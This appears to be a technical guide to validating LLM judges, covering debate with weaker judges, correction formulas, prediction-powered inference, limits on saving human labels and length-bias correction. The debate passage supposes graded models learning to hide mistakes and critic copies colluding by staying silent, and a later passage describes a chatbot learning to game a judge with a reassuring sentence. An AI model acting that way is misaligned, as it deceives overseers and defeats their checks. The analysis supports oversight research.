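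However, a weak correlation can accompany a large practical difference. Suppose a judge answers 70% of questions correctly, and its verdicts are right on 85% of those questions and 65% of the others. The correlation between a correct answer and a correct verdict is only 0.22, yet the judge's error rate rises from 15% to 35% on questions it can't answer. So the weak correlations Lin and colleagues found are compatible with the large gaps Krumdick and colleagues report.

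The choice of measure also matters when comparing whole models. Lin and colleagues scored judges with F1, which combines the share of correct answers a judge accepts with the share of accepted answers that are correct. F1 gives little weight to wrong answers when most answers are correct. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* looks only at wrong outputs and finds that a model's Elo rating doesn't predict how many it will catch. A tester should therefore use benchmark scores only to shortlist judges, if at all, and choose between them by specificity on the ladder.

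Lin and colleagues also gave each judge its own answer as the reference. This raised the partial correlation by 0.35 on average, and they recommend it for making benchmark scores a better guide to judging skill. But if a judge follows its own answer, its verdict will be correct only when that answer is correct, so the correlation can rise without any improvement in judging. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved judgements only for judges that answered more than half of the questions correctly.

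For a graded model stronger than the judge, the method has a strict limit. If each question has one right answer and the judge accepts only answers that match its own, it can accept a correct answer only where it was right itself. Its sensitivity therefore can't exceed

judge's own accuracy / graded model's accuracy

A judge that answers 60% of questions correctly can accept at most 75% of the correct answers from a model that gets 80% right, and at most 63% from one that gets 95% right. The judges in the study were mostly stronger than the models they graded, so this limit would rarely have mattered.

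### Debate as an aid to weaker judges

When there is no answer key, another model can look for mistakes and report them to the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a form of debate in which a proposer answers a question and defends its answer. A critic, a second copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. A weaker judge then decides whether the answer is correct. The comparison condition, called consultancy, leaves out the critic, so the judge reads only the proposer's answer and defence.

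In this experiment the judge saw the whole problem, whereas earlier experiments often hid part of the evidence, which let debaters help by quoting it. The critic could also choose its side, while some earlier studies made models argue for answers they would not have given. The tasks were 976 programming problems, with tests to check the solutions, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out the rule that changes one grid into another.

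Elasky and colleagues measured macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. A judge that accepts everything gets a low score even if most answers are correct.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved by proposer's model | Solved by judge's model | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
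| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

In the first three pairings, debate reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct answers it rejected stayed roughly the same. Accepting fewer wrong answers is more valuable for training than rejecting fewer correct ones, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the graded model to repeat the mistake. The last two results are compatible with no effect, though they don't rule out a gain of a few points.

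Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objections, not just summarise them. Neither condition held in the two failed pairings, where the critics were no better than the judges. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked for itself in 82% of the reviewed consultancies but only 31% of the debates. In the successful pairings, the judge had checked in at least 91% of the debates. Because both conditions failed in the same pairings, and there were only five pairings, the study can't show which condition matters more.

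The gain from debate also depended on how well the judge did alone. With a simpler prompt, Qwen3.5-35B judged better on its own, and the gain halved to 7.3 points. With Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, the gain fell to 3.3 points. In both cases, scores with debate hardly changed, while scores without it rose. Testing debate against a badly prompted judge will therefore overestimate its value.

For a single verdict, judges did just as well when they read only the answer and the critic's first statement, without rebuttals. Adding a second consultant to defend another answer didn't help. A company could therefore ask for one answer, one critique and one verdict, and add this as a condition on the ladder. It should also score the critic's verdicts, because a critic that is no better than the judge is unlikely to help.

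In the successful pairings, judges that saw the critique came within three points of the critic's own score, so it would be simpler to let the stronger model grade the answers itself. On the programming problems, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.80 as an unaided judge, and Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.83 with debate. Debate makes more sense when the company doesn't want to rely on the stronger model's verdict, because a weaker judge or a person can check a specific objection, such as an input that makes the program fail.

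### Graded models that people cannot check

In all of these tests, the right answers were available from a person or another source. The graded model was more capable than the judge but less accurate than the answer key. Researchers call this arrangement sandwiching, and Elasky and colleagues trace it to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. It is less clear whether the results would hold for a model whose answers no expert can check.

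One approach is to measure how specificity changes along the ladder and extend the trend. A tester can check this method where labels exist by predicting the top level from the lower ones. If specificity is 88%, 84%, 80% and 76% at the first four levels, a steady trend would give 72% at the fifth. If the measured value is 50%, the trend has failed and the tester has no basis for extending it. If it is 71%, extending the trend gives a reasonable guess for the next level, but not for five levels up.

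A larger capability gap may also differ in kind from the gaps in these tests. Researchers usually create a gap by choosing a small judge, which makes fairly different mistakes from a large graded model. The trend that Goel and colleagues found suggests that two frontier models would share more of their mistakes. A frontier judge could therefore miss errors in a stronger model's answers, and tests with smaller models would not have revealed this weakness.

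The evidence on critics is also mixed. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models were better at criticising answers but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Which effect is stronger at larger gaps in strength is an open question. In one set of four oversight games, debate had the highest success rate at a given gap, but success fell for every method as the supervised model grew stronger.

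The debate experiments gave the proposer and critic no incentive to mislead the judge. A model trained to win the judge's approval might learn to hide its mistakes, and a critic that is a copy of that model might learn not to mention them. Elasky and colleagues tested verdicts on finished answers and did not train any models on those verdicts. They also leave open whether debate would help with open-ended work such as research plans, where there may be no single decisive objection.

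Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, which is the strongest argument for optimism. The models in the debate study solved 60% to 74% of the problems but were right about 76% to 91% of proposed answers. Executed code and formal proof checkers can even confirm results that no person could have produced. The support company could similarly have its chatbot list every order, discount and exchange rate behind a refund, so that a simple program can check the total. But a program can't confirm that the chatbot applied the right refund policy in an unusual case.

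Combining a judge with a small number of human labels also has limited benefit. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* argues that this can't do better than doubling the number of labels would.

If the most accurate model used to test the judge was right on 85% of the refund questions and the new chatbot is right on 95%, the company should report the judge's scores for the new chatbot as unvalidated. It can also check the judge's verdicts against later outcomes. A refund that the accounts department has to reverse a month later was probably wrong, even if nobody could tell at the time. These outcomes take time to collect and don't reveal mistakes that nobody notices, but using them doesn't require a grader more capable than the chatbot.

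## Correcting a judge's scores with human labels, and the limits of doing so

A team can use reference labels to correct a judge's scores as well as to check whether the judge works. The team first settles on one reading of its rubric, then measures how often the judge errs in each direction and uses those error rates to make the correction.

### The correction formula

Suppose the support company's judge has a specificity q₀ of 0.7 and a sensitivity q₁ of 0.9. Let θ be the true share of correct replies and p the share that the judge accepts. The accepted replies are the correct ones that the judge recognises plus the incorrect ones that it misses:

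p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct replies and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If it accepts 60% of all replies, the corrected score is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%. Counting confirms this, since with 500 correct and 500 incorrect replies, the judge accepts 450 of the correct ones and 150 of the incorrect ones, or 600 out of 1,000. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

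This judge's raw score is too high for a chatbot that is right less than 75% of the time and too low for one that is right more often. The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J and equals 0.6 here. A chatbot whose accuracy improves by 10 points therefore gains only 6 points on the judge's score. If J were zero, the judge would accept correct and incorrect replies equally often, and its scores could not be used to estimate the chatbot's accuracy.

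A judge with these error rates should accept between 30% and 90% of replies, whatever their quality. If it accepts 93% of a large sample, the formula gives an impossible result of 105%, so the error rates must be wrong for those replies.

### The confidence interval and when human labels alone are better

The company doesn't know q₀ and q₁ exactly, because it estimates them from a limited number of labelled replies (the calibration set). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. It is based on the variance

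Var(θ) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of replies that only the judge has graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct replies in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues also add one or two invented successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more reliable for small samples.

With 1,000 judged replies and 100 labelled replies of each kind, the interval for the corrected estimate of 50% runs from about 39% to 60%. An ordinary interval around the raw score would run from 57% to 63% and miss the true value. In simulations with the same error rates, Lee and colleagues found that the corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the raw intervals almost never did, except at a few values of θ.

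Running the judge on an unlimited number of replies would only shrink the margin of error from about 10 points to 9, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

Lee and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the labels between correct and incorrect replies in the proportion

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]

If the judge accepts 84% of replies, a calibration set of about 50 incorrect and 150 correct replies would give an interval 16% shorter than an even split would, assuming unlimited verdicts from the judge. This split is hard to arrange because nobody knows which replies are correct before labelling them. Planted errors can supply incorrect replies, but if they are too easy to catch, the judge's specificity will look too high. Choosing replies by the judge's verdict is worse, because a calibration set of only accepted replies would show a sensitivity of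 100% and a specificity of zero, whatever the judge's real error rates.

The company could also ignore the judge and report the share of correct replies in a random sample of 200. At a true rate of 50%, the margin of error would be 6.9 points, which is smaller than the corrected judge could achieve with unlimited verdicts. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using. With a large calibration set and unlimited verdicts, the corrected score is more precise than the labels alone if

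θ(1 − θ) ≥ [(1 − θ)q₀(1 − q₀) + θq₁(1 − q₁)] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

A judge with 70% specificity and 90% sensitivity never meets this condition. If the two rates are equal, both must be at least 85.4% to meet it. When both are 90%, the correction is worthwhile for graded models that are right between 17% and 83% of the time. When both are 95%, that range widens to between 6% and 94%, which still excludes a chatbot that is right 95% of the time.

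Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous models, and none met the condition. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini met it. A team therefore has to check the condition on its own data.

### Reusing old labels for a new graded model

The formula is attractive mainly because a company could label one calibration set and use it for every later version of its chatbot. Whether this works depends on what has changed. The table applies the old calibration (q₀ = 0.7 and q₁ = 0.9) to three cases.

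| | True share correct | Sensitivity | Specificity | Judge reports | Corrected with old calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old chatbot | 50% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 60% | 50% |
| Better chatbot, same error rates | 80% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 78% | 80% |
| Better chatbot, lower specificity | 80% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 82% | 86.7% |

In the second row, only the share of correct replies has changed, and the formula still gives the right answer. It uses the judge's separate error rates for correct and incorrect replies, so a change in their proportions doesn't bias the result. Lee and colleagues regard this as the formula's main advantage over other methods.

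In the third row, the better chatbot's mistakes are harder to spot, as often happens with stronger graded models, and the judge now catches half of them. The raw score is 2 points too high, and the corrected score is 6.7 points too high. Missing more of the mistakes raises the share of answers that the judge accepts by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 points, and dividing by J turns those 4 points into 6.7. With the new specificity, the formula would give the correct score, (0.82 − 0.5) / 0.4 = 80%.

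Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could change a judge's error rates. They suggest estimating the rates separately for groups such as short and long replies, correcting each group's scores and then combining the results. This works if the new chatbot writes more long replies of a familiar kind, but not if its replies contain new kinds of mistakes.

Error rates do differ this much between real models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 4 31B judged two models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions. In biology, the judge's J was 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. In maths, the values were close, at 0.64 and 0.67. One comparison that used a shared calibration ranked the two models in the wrong order, with an interval that made the wrong ranking look certain.

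Fiedler recommends estimating J for each graded model and sharing a calibration between models only if the interval for the difference in J includes zero. He treats this as a minimum requirement, and it can miss serious problems. For another judge in maths, the interval ran from −0.25 to +0.02, which meets the requirement even though the difference could be large.

J can also stay the same when the error rates change. Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the new chatbot are both 0.8, so J is still 0.6. If 80% of the chatbot's replies are correct, the judge accepts 68% of all replies, and the old calibration corrects this to an estimate of 63%. A tester should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately. This requires new labels for the new chatbot, but a team that has them can put them to better use.

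### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for combining a small set of real measurements with many predictions from a model. With a judge, it takes four steps:

1. Have the judge grade a large number of the new chatbot's replies. Suppose it accepts 82% of 10,000.
2. Draw a separate random sample, say 200 replies, and have both people and the judge grade it.
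3. Calculate the judge's average error on this sample. Suppose the judge accepts 20 of the 40 incorrect replies and rejects 16 of the 160 correct ones. It then accepts 164 replies when 160 are correct, so its score is 2 points too high.
4. Subtract the average error from the large-sample score: 82% − 2% = 80%.

The method doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity, so it also works with scores from 1 to 5. The judge's errors, however large, make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the labelled sample measures them.

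It can even make the estimate less precise than the labels alone. A tuned version therefore adjusts how much the judge's verdicts count:

θ = share correct in the sample + λ × (judge's score on the large set − judge's score on the sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the four steps above. Suppose the sample happens to contain easy replies, so the judge accepts 86% of it but only 82% of the large set. With λ at 0.43, the estimate drops by 0.43 × 4 = 1.7 points to compensate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ. Teams usually estimate the best λ from the same labels, which can introduce a small bias when there are few labels.

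The next table compares the methods for the new chatbot, using the 200 labels and 10,000 verdicts in the example.

| Method | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 points |
| Correction formula, with newly estimated error rates | ±12.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±5.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ (about 0.43) | ±5.1 points |

The correction formula does so badly because J is only 0.4 for this chatbot, and dividing by J magnifies every sampling error. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the formula in large samples, provided the labelled and unlabelled replies come from the same source.

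That condition is essential. For the old chatbot, the judge's score was 10 points too high (60% instead of 50%). If the company subtracted those 10 points from the 78% in the second row of the earlier table, it would get 68%, when the true figure is 80%, even though the judge's error rates hadn't changed. The formula is therefore the right correction for old labels, but only if the judge's error rates are the same. With new labels from the current chatbot, tuned prediction-powered inference is the better choice.

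### Why a judge can save at most half of the labels

In the example, tuning makes 200 labels about as informative as 241, a small gain from 10,000 judge verdicts. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the graded model, no unbiased method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

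- Labels and verdicts are both yes or no.
- People label a random sample, and the replies that only the judge grades come from the same source.
- The method is unbiased whatever the judge's error rates are, and uses only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the questions.
- The judge's verdicts match the labels at least half of the time, but no more often than the graded model is right.

The proof has two parts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt first show that no unbiased method can be more precise than tuned prediction-powered inference. For this they use the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result on the lowest variance an unbiased estimate can have. They then work out how many human labels this method can save.

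The judge in effect sorts replies into two piles. Of 1,000 replies from the new chatbot, it accepts 820, of which 720 are correct (88%), and rejects 180, of which 80 are correct (44%). We can estimate the size of each pile from thousands of verdicts, but we can estimate the share of correct replies in each pile only from human labels. This takes more labels when the piles contain a more even mix of correct and incorrect replies. If a share r of a pile is correct, the variance of the labels within it is r(1 − r). The average over both piles, weighted by size, is 0.132, which is only 17% lower than the variance for all replies together, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

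To see why it can't remove more than half, let b be the share of replies that the graded model gets right, and suppose we guess each label from the judge's verdict. There are only four fixed rules for doing this: follow the verdict, reverse it, always guess "correct" or always guess "incorrect". Under the theorem's assumptions, none of these rules is right for more than a share b of the replies.

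Now suppose that the guesses are random, but match the share of correct replies in each pile. In a pile where a share r is correct, such a guess is wrong with probability 2r(1 − r), which is exactly twice the variance. Random guessing also can't beat the best fixed rule, so it is wrong at least 1 − b of the time. The average variance within the piles is therefore at least (1 − b)/2. Since the variance of all labels together is b(1 − b), the share that remains is at least

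[(1 − b)/2] / [b(1 − b)] = 1/(2b)

This is never less than one half, because b can't exceed 1. Labels can therefore become at most 2b times as informative. For a graded model that is right 80% of the time, the limit is 1.6, so 200 labels could be at most as informative as 320 would otherwise be. The limit approaches two only when the graded model is almost perfect.

(The judge in the example matches the labels on 82% of replies, slightly more than the chatbot's 80%, so it narrowly falls outside the theorem. Its actual saving is still far below the limit.)

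High agreement between a judge and human labels doesn't guarantee that fewer labels are needed. For example, if a chatbot is right 90% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its replies at random, the judge agrees with the labels on 82% of replies and reports the correct score of 90%. But the replies it accepts are no more likely to be correct than the ones it rejects, so confirming that score would take as many human labels as measuring the chatbot's accuracy without a judge.

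### Savings in practice and what the theorem leaves open

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt also calculated how far a judge could reduce the need for human labels on real benchmarks, at most, using models that were current in 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the judge could less than double the value of each human label in almost every case, and often added much less, except when the strongest models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker one. With GPT-4 judging answers on MT-Bench, the value came close to doubling for some models but never did. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it less than doubled even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

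Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. Earlier studies the paper reviews usually found that a judge made labels less than 50% more informative.

The saving can be much smaller if the graded model is better than the judge on every question. Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own. It answers 70% correctly, and two graded models get those same questions right plus some others, for totals of 80% and 90%. Whenever a graded model is wrong, the judge has the same wrong answer and accepts it. The 80% model therefore scores 70 + 20 = 90%, and the 90% model scores 70 + 10 = 80%, so the weaker model ranks higher. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt show that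 in this situation the judge can make human labels at most 12.5% more informative.

The theorem still leaves several ways to save more labels. The most important is to use the judge on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing it. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the graded model, where ε is less than 1, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε. A judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity makes a quarter as many mistakes as a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, so the limit is 8. The actual figure for that judge is about 3.7, so 200 labels with the judge are as useful as roughly 740 without it.

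Choosing more carefully which replies to label might also help, since the theorem assumes a simple random sample. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt tried dividing MMLU into its 57 subjects. The factor stayed below two in every subject when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, but exceeded two in six subjects when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4.

The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that use outside information about the judge. Reusing an old calibration can remove the need for nearly all of the labels if the judge's error rates haven't changed, but the company has to assume this without checking. A method with some bias is sometimes closer to the truth on average than an unbiased one.

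### Putting bounds on the judge's error rates

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, make this trade deliberately. Their method, released in April 2026, looks for the combination of failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that best explains both the human labels and the judge's verdicts. It considers only error rates within certain bounds, which stops a small, unlucky sample from producing implausible ones. (Shen and colleagues count a failure as the positive case, so their true-positive rate is the specificity and their false-positive rate is one minus the sensitivity.)

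The bounds are the ends of 75% credible intervals calculated from the labelled sample. Each interval contains the true rate with 75% probability, given the data and an initial assumption that all rates are equally likely. In the example with 200 labels, the judge caught 20 of 40 incorrect replies and accepted 144 of 160 correct ones, so the intervals are about 41% to 59% for specificity and 87% to 92% for sensitivity. They become narrower with more labels.

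Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies. It reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation, by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods. A version that first divides the items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. If the error comes mostly from random variation, these reductions are equivalent to having about 10% and 43% more labels. The reductions were largest when labels were scarce.

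These results don't show that the method helps when the graded model is strong. In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 8B checked the output of a model with half a billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B judged Alpaca-7B, a model from 2023. It is also a little surprising that the bounds help at all, because they come from labels that the method already uses. Shen and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover this double use of the data.

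Their theory instead covers fixed error rates, and it shows that if these are wrong, the estimate has a bias that doesn't go away as the company collects more labels and verdicts in the same proportion. Suppose the company fixes the judge's error rates at the values for the old chatbot, with a specificity of 0.7, when the specificity for the new one is 0.5. With 200 labels and 10,000 verdicts, the method would estimate that about 86% of replies are correct. The labels alone would give the correct estimate of 80%, but the far more numerous verdicts outweigh them. Bounds should therefore come from labels for the current graded model, or be wide enough to allow for a change.

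The graded model's failure rate determines which of the judge's error rates matters more. For a chatbot that fails 5% of the time, a small mistake in the assumed sensitivity (the share of correct replies the judge accepts) biases the result 19 times as much as an equal mistake in the specificity (the share of failures it catches), because there are 19 times as many correct replies. Companies that test strong models tend to worry about missed failures, but to estimate the overall failure rate they also need to know very precisely how often the judge rejects correct replies.

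### When comparisons can't separate bias from quality

All of these methods need some human labels, which cost more than the judge's own verdicts. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (July 2026), Xu, Zeng and colleagues showed that the judge's pairwise comparisons alone don't contain the information needed to remove a known bias, such as a preference for long answers.

They use a common model of pairwise judging, in which the probability that the judge prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b depends on

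(sₐ − s_b) + c(xₐ − x_b) + κ

Here s is the quality of an answer, x is its length or another visible feature, c is the judge's bias towards that feature, and κ is its preference for the first position. Suppose the judge treats long answers as one unit better than short ones. The long answers may be one unit better and the judge unbiased (c = 0), or the answers may be equally good and the judge may add one unit for length (c = 1). Both explanations predict the same probability for every comparison, so no number of verdicts can decide between them. The tester can, however, separate position bias from quality by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders.

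Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. Changing the assumed length bias did not change how well the model fitted the data, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Software that reports a "debiased" score must therefore rely on an assumption about the bias, usually that length is unrelated to quality. It then removes the part of the score that correlates with length.

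The correction helps when that assumption is roughly true and hurts when it is not.

| Test set | Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, pairs where the worse answer looks attractive ("Neighbor") | Agreement with human labels | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| LLMBar, ordinary pairs | Agreement with human labels | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| SummEval, news summaries | Share of the best summaries found | 0.52 | 0.43 |
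| Nectar, chatbot answers | Share of the two best answers found | 0.58 | 0.52 |

On SummEval, people gave longer summaries higher scores, presumably because they covered more of the article. Removing the effect of length therefore removed part of the real difference in quality. The Nectar result is weaker evidence, since its reference rankings come from GPT-4, which may favour long answers. Xu and colleagues used human labels to fit the correction, so the improvement on LLMBar doesn't show that the correction works without them.

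In the simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between length and quality reached a threshold that ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up. A tester can't calculate this correlation without knowing the quality of the answers.

Xu and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to collect a few pairs for which the better answer is known, and to apply the correction only if it agrees with them at least as often as the uncorrected ranking does. With 10 or more such pairs, no harmful correction passed this check in their tests on 60 sets of answers, although the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 6%. The check was also very strict. Even with 40 pairs, the correction passed only 59% of the time where length had nothing to do with quality.

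The other remedy is to write a short and an elaborate version of each answer with the same content. Since the two versions are equal in quality, any consistent preference for one is evidence of the judge's bias. Comparing two versions of each of 40 answers gave clear evidence of the size of the bias. This method works only if the extra words add nothing of value. If the longer version of a support reply also explains where to find the refund button, the judge may be right to prefer it, because some customers will need that explanation.

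## Testing conditions together and deciding when to test again

A judge can pass a separate test for each condition and still fail when the conditions occur together, as they will at the support company. The company's new chatbot writes longer replies in an unfamiliar style and makes fewer, subtler mistakes, and the rubric's only criterion is whether a reply is "helpful".

### Why separate passes can add up to a failure

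Suppose the company accepts a loss of up to eight points in each test. The figures below are invented, and every cell has the same share of correct replies.

| Judge's accuracy | Short inputs | Long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old chatbot | 88% | 83% |
| Stronger new chatbot | 81% | 68% |

The judge loses five points on long inputs and seven on the stronger chatbot, so it passes both tests. If the two losses simply added up, its accuracy on long inputs from the new chatbot would be 88 − 5 − 7 = 76%, already below the pass mark. The measured 68% is another eight points lower. This extra loss is the interaction:

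68 − 81 − 83 + 88 = −8 points

The choice of scale doesn't explain it. If each condition multiplied the judge's odds of being right by a fixed factor, the predicted accuracy would be 74%.

An interaction like this could arise because each condition removes something that helped the judge handle the other. In a short reply, the judge can redo a suspicious calculation. In a long reply from the old chatbot, the mistake may be obvious enough to notice despite the length. When a subtle mistake is on page 12, the judge has neither advantage, and a vague rubric doesn't specify what to look for.

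Published results show much larger interactions. On ContextualJudgeBench, adding the separate effects of long answers and long sources predicts a consistent accuracy of 65% when both are long, but six strong judges reached 21%. Differences in the mix of criteria may explain much of the gap, so a tester should match the cells as closely as possible.

In the invented example, showing that an interaction exists takes about 757 items per cell if every cell has different items. Showing that the judge does worse in the combined cell than at baseline takes only about 64 per cell. The company needs the baseline comparison to make its decision, and needs to test for an interaction only if it wants to know why the judge fails.

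### Choosing which combinations to test

Four conditions with two levels each give 16 cells. With 247 labelled items per cell at $42 a label, the full design would cost about $166,000. But only changes in the kind of output or the graded model require new labels, so four labelled sets can cover all 16 cells, for about $41,500.

If that is still too much, the company can test in stages:

1. Test the baseline and the combination closest to what the company will deploy.
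2. If the judge passes on that combination, stop. Check sensitivity and specificity separately, since opposite errors can cancel out in the accuracy.
3. If it fails, take away one condition at a time. Shorten the inputs, then restore them and give the judge a precise rubric, and so on. The change that recovers the most accuracy points to the most promising remedy.

This takes at most six cells. The common statistical shortcut of testing a balanced half of all combinations suits this problem less well. It measures each condition's effect on its own, but it can't distinguish, for example, an interaction between length and model strength from one between style and rubric.

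The company should also consider how common each combination is. If 30% of the new chatbot's replies are long, the judge's average accuracy across all its replies is 0.7 × 81 + 0.3 × 68 ≈ 77%. Having people grade the long replies would be better than rejecting the judge altogether.

### A pass mark for each use of the scores

| Use | Most harmful errors | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking versions | Errors that favour one version | Agrees with people on the order of at least 80% of close pairs |
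| Estimating a failure rate | Errors that remain after correction | Corrected rate has a margin of error of at most 3 points |
| Training on the scores | Wrong outputs that the judge accepts | Specificity of at least 90% on outputs from late in training |

The marks in the table are only examples, but the differences between the rows are real. A judge that accepts 3% of wrong refunds hardly distorts an estimated failure rate. But if the wrong refunds it accepts all end with the same reassuring sentence, training on its scores can teach the chatbot to add that sentence to every wrong refund.

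A grading system can also be good enough for ranking but not for decisions about single outputs. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) took 79 health consultations and their physician-written grading criteria from OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark and adapted them for use in Japan. It then graded 18 models with both the adapted criteria and a plain machine translation. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.817, which means that, without ties, they put about 91% of pairs of models in the same order. But verdicts flipped on 17.7% of the criteria whose wording had changed, compared with 7.3% when the grader repeated the same grading. A model trained on the individual verdicts would therefore learn different things from the two versions.

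When experts disagree, some teams base the pass mark on how well the experts agree. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), HealthBench's GPT-4.1 grader has a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians' labels, while physicians compared with each other score between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme. The paper attributes the grader's modest score largely to this disagreement. That is plausible, but an average can't confirm it, because a grader could score 0.709 while making mistakes on cases where every physician agrees. Reporting results for the unanimous cases separately would show whether this grader makes such mistakes.

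*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives a more explicit rule. Three senior physicians graded responses to 159 items, and the researchers compared each physician with a reference based on the other two. The automated grader passes if its macro-F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. Comparing the grader with individual experts is sensible, but the second condition makes a poor grader more likely to pass on a small test, because the interval widens with fewer items. Requiring the lower end of the interval to meet the threshold would avoid this.

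### Judges that rank distant models well and close ones badly

For ranking, the pass mark has to be set using models as close in quality as those the company wants to compare. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) checked eight automatic evaluators against the human rankings of Chatbot Arena. They computed Kendall's tau over all pairs of models, as benchmark developers usually do, and then over only the pairs whose automatic scores differed by less than a set margin.

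| Evaluator | All pairs | Under 10 points apart | Under 5 points | Under 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 0.869 | 0.730 | 0.517 | 0.196 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 0.763 | 0.616 | 0.319 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0.207 |

Recent papers had reported improvements of about two points on these benchmarks. For pairs two points apart, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval chose the same order as people about 60% of the time, compared with 93% overall (ignoring ties) and the 50% expected from guessing.

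The judge is probably not the only cause of the low correlations. AlpacaEval uses 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. A two-point gap could easily reverse with a different set of prompts, even if every verdict were right. The human rankings are also least certain for close models. Whatever the cause, a two-point gain is weak evidence that a model has improved. The models and judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer judges may do better.

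The choice of baseline matters too. AlpacaEval compares every model with a single baseline, so models much weaker than the baseline lose nearly every comparison and are hard to tell apart. WildBench averages the results from three baselines. For pairs of models less than two points apart, averaging gave a tau of 0.455, while no single baseline gave a tau above zero. But the published scores include only 11 such pairs, of which WildBench ordered 8 correctly. When Xu and colleagues mixed baselines on AlpacaEval without increasing the number of comparisons, they found no consistent improvement.

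A company with three or four versions of a chatbot has too few to calculate a useful correlation between human and judge scores. It can instead have people and the judge grade the same replies from two close versions. If people rate the new version three points higher than the old one and the judge rates it one point lower, the judge isn't fit for that comparison, even if it ranks models well on a public leaderboard.

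### Events that call for a new test

| Event | What to run |
|---|---|
| New graded model | A newly labelled sample of its outputs, including the likely combination of conditions |
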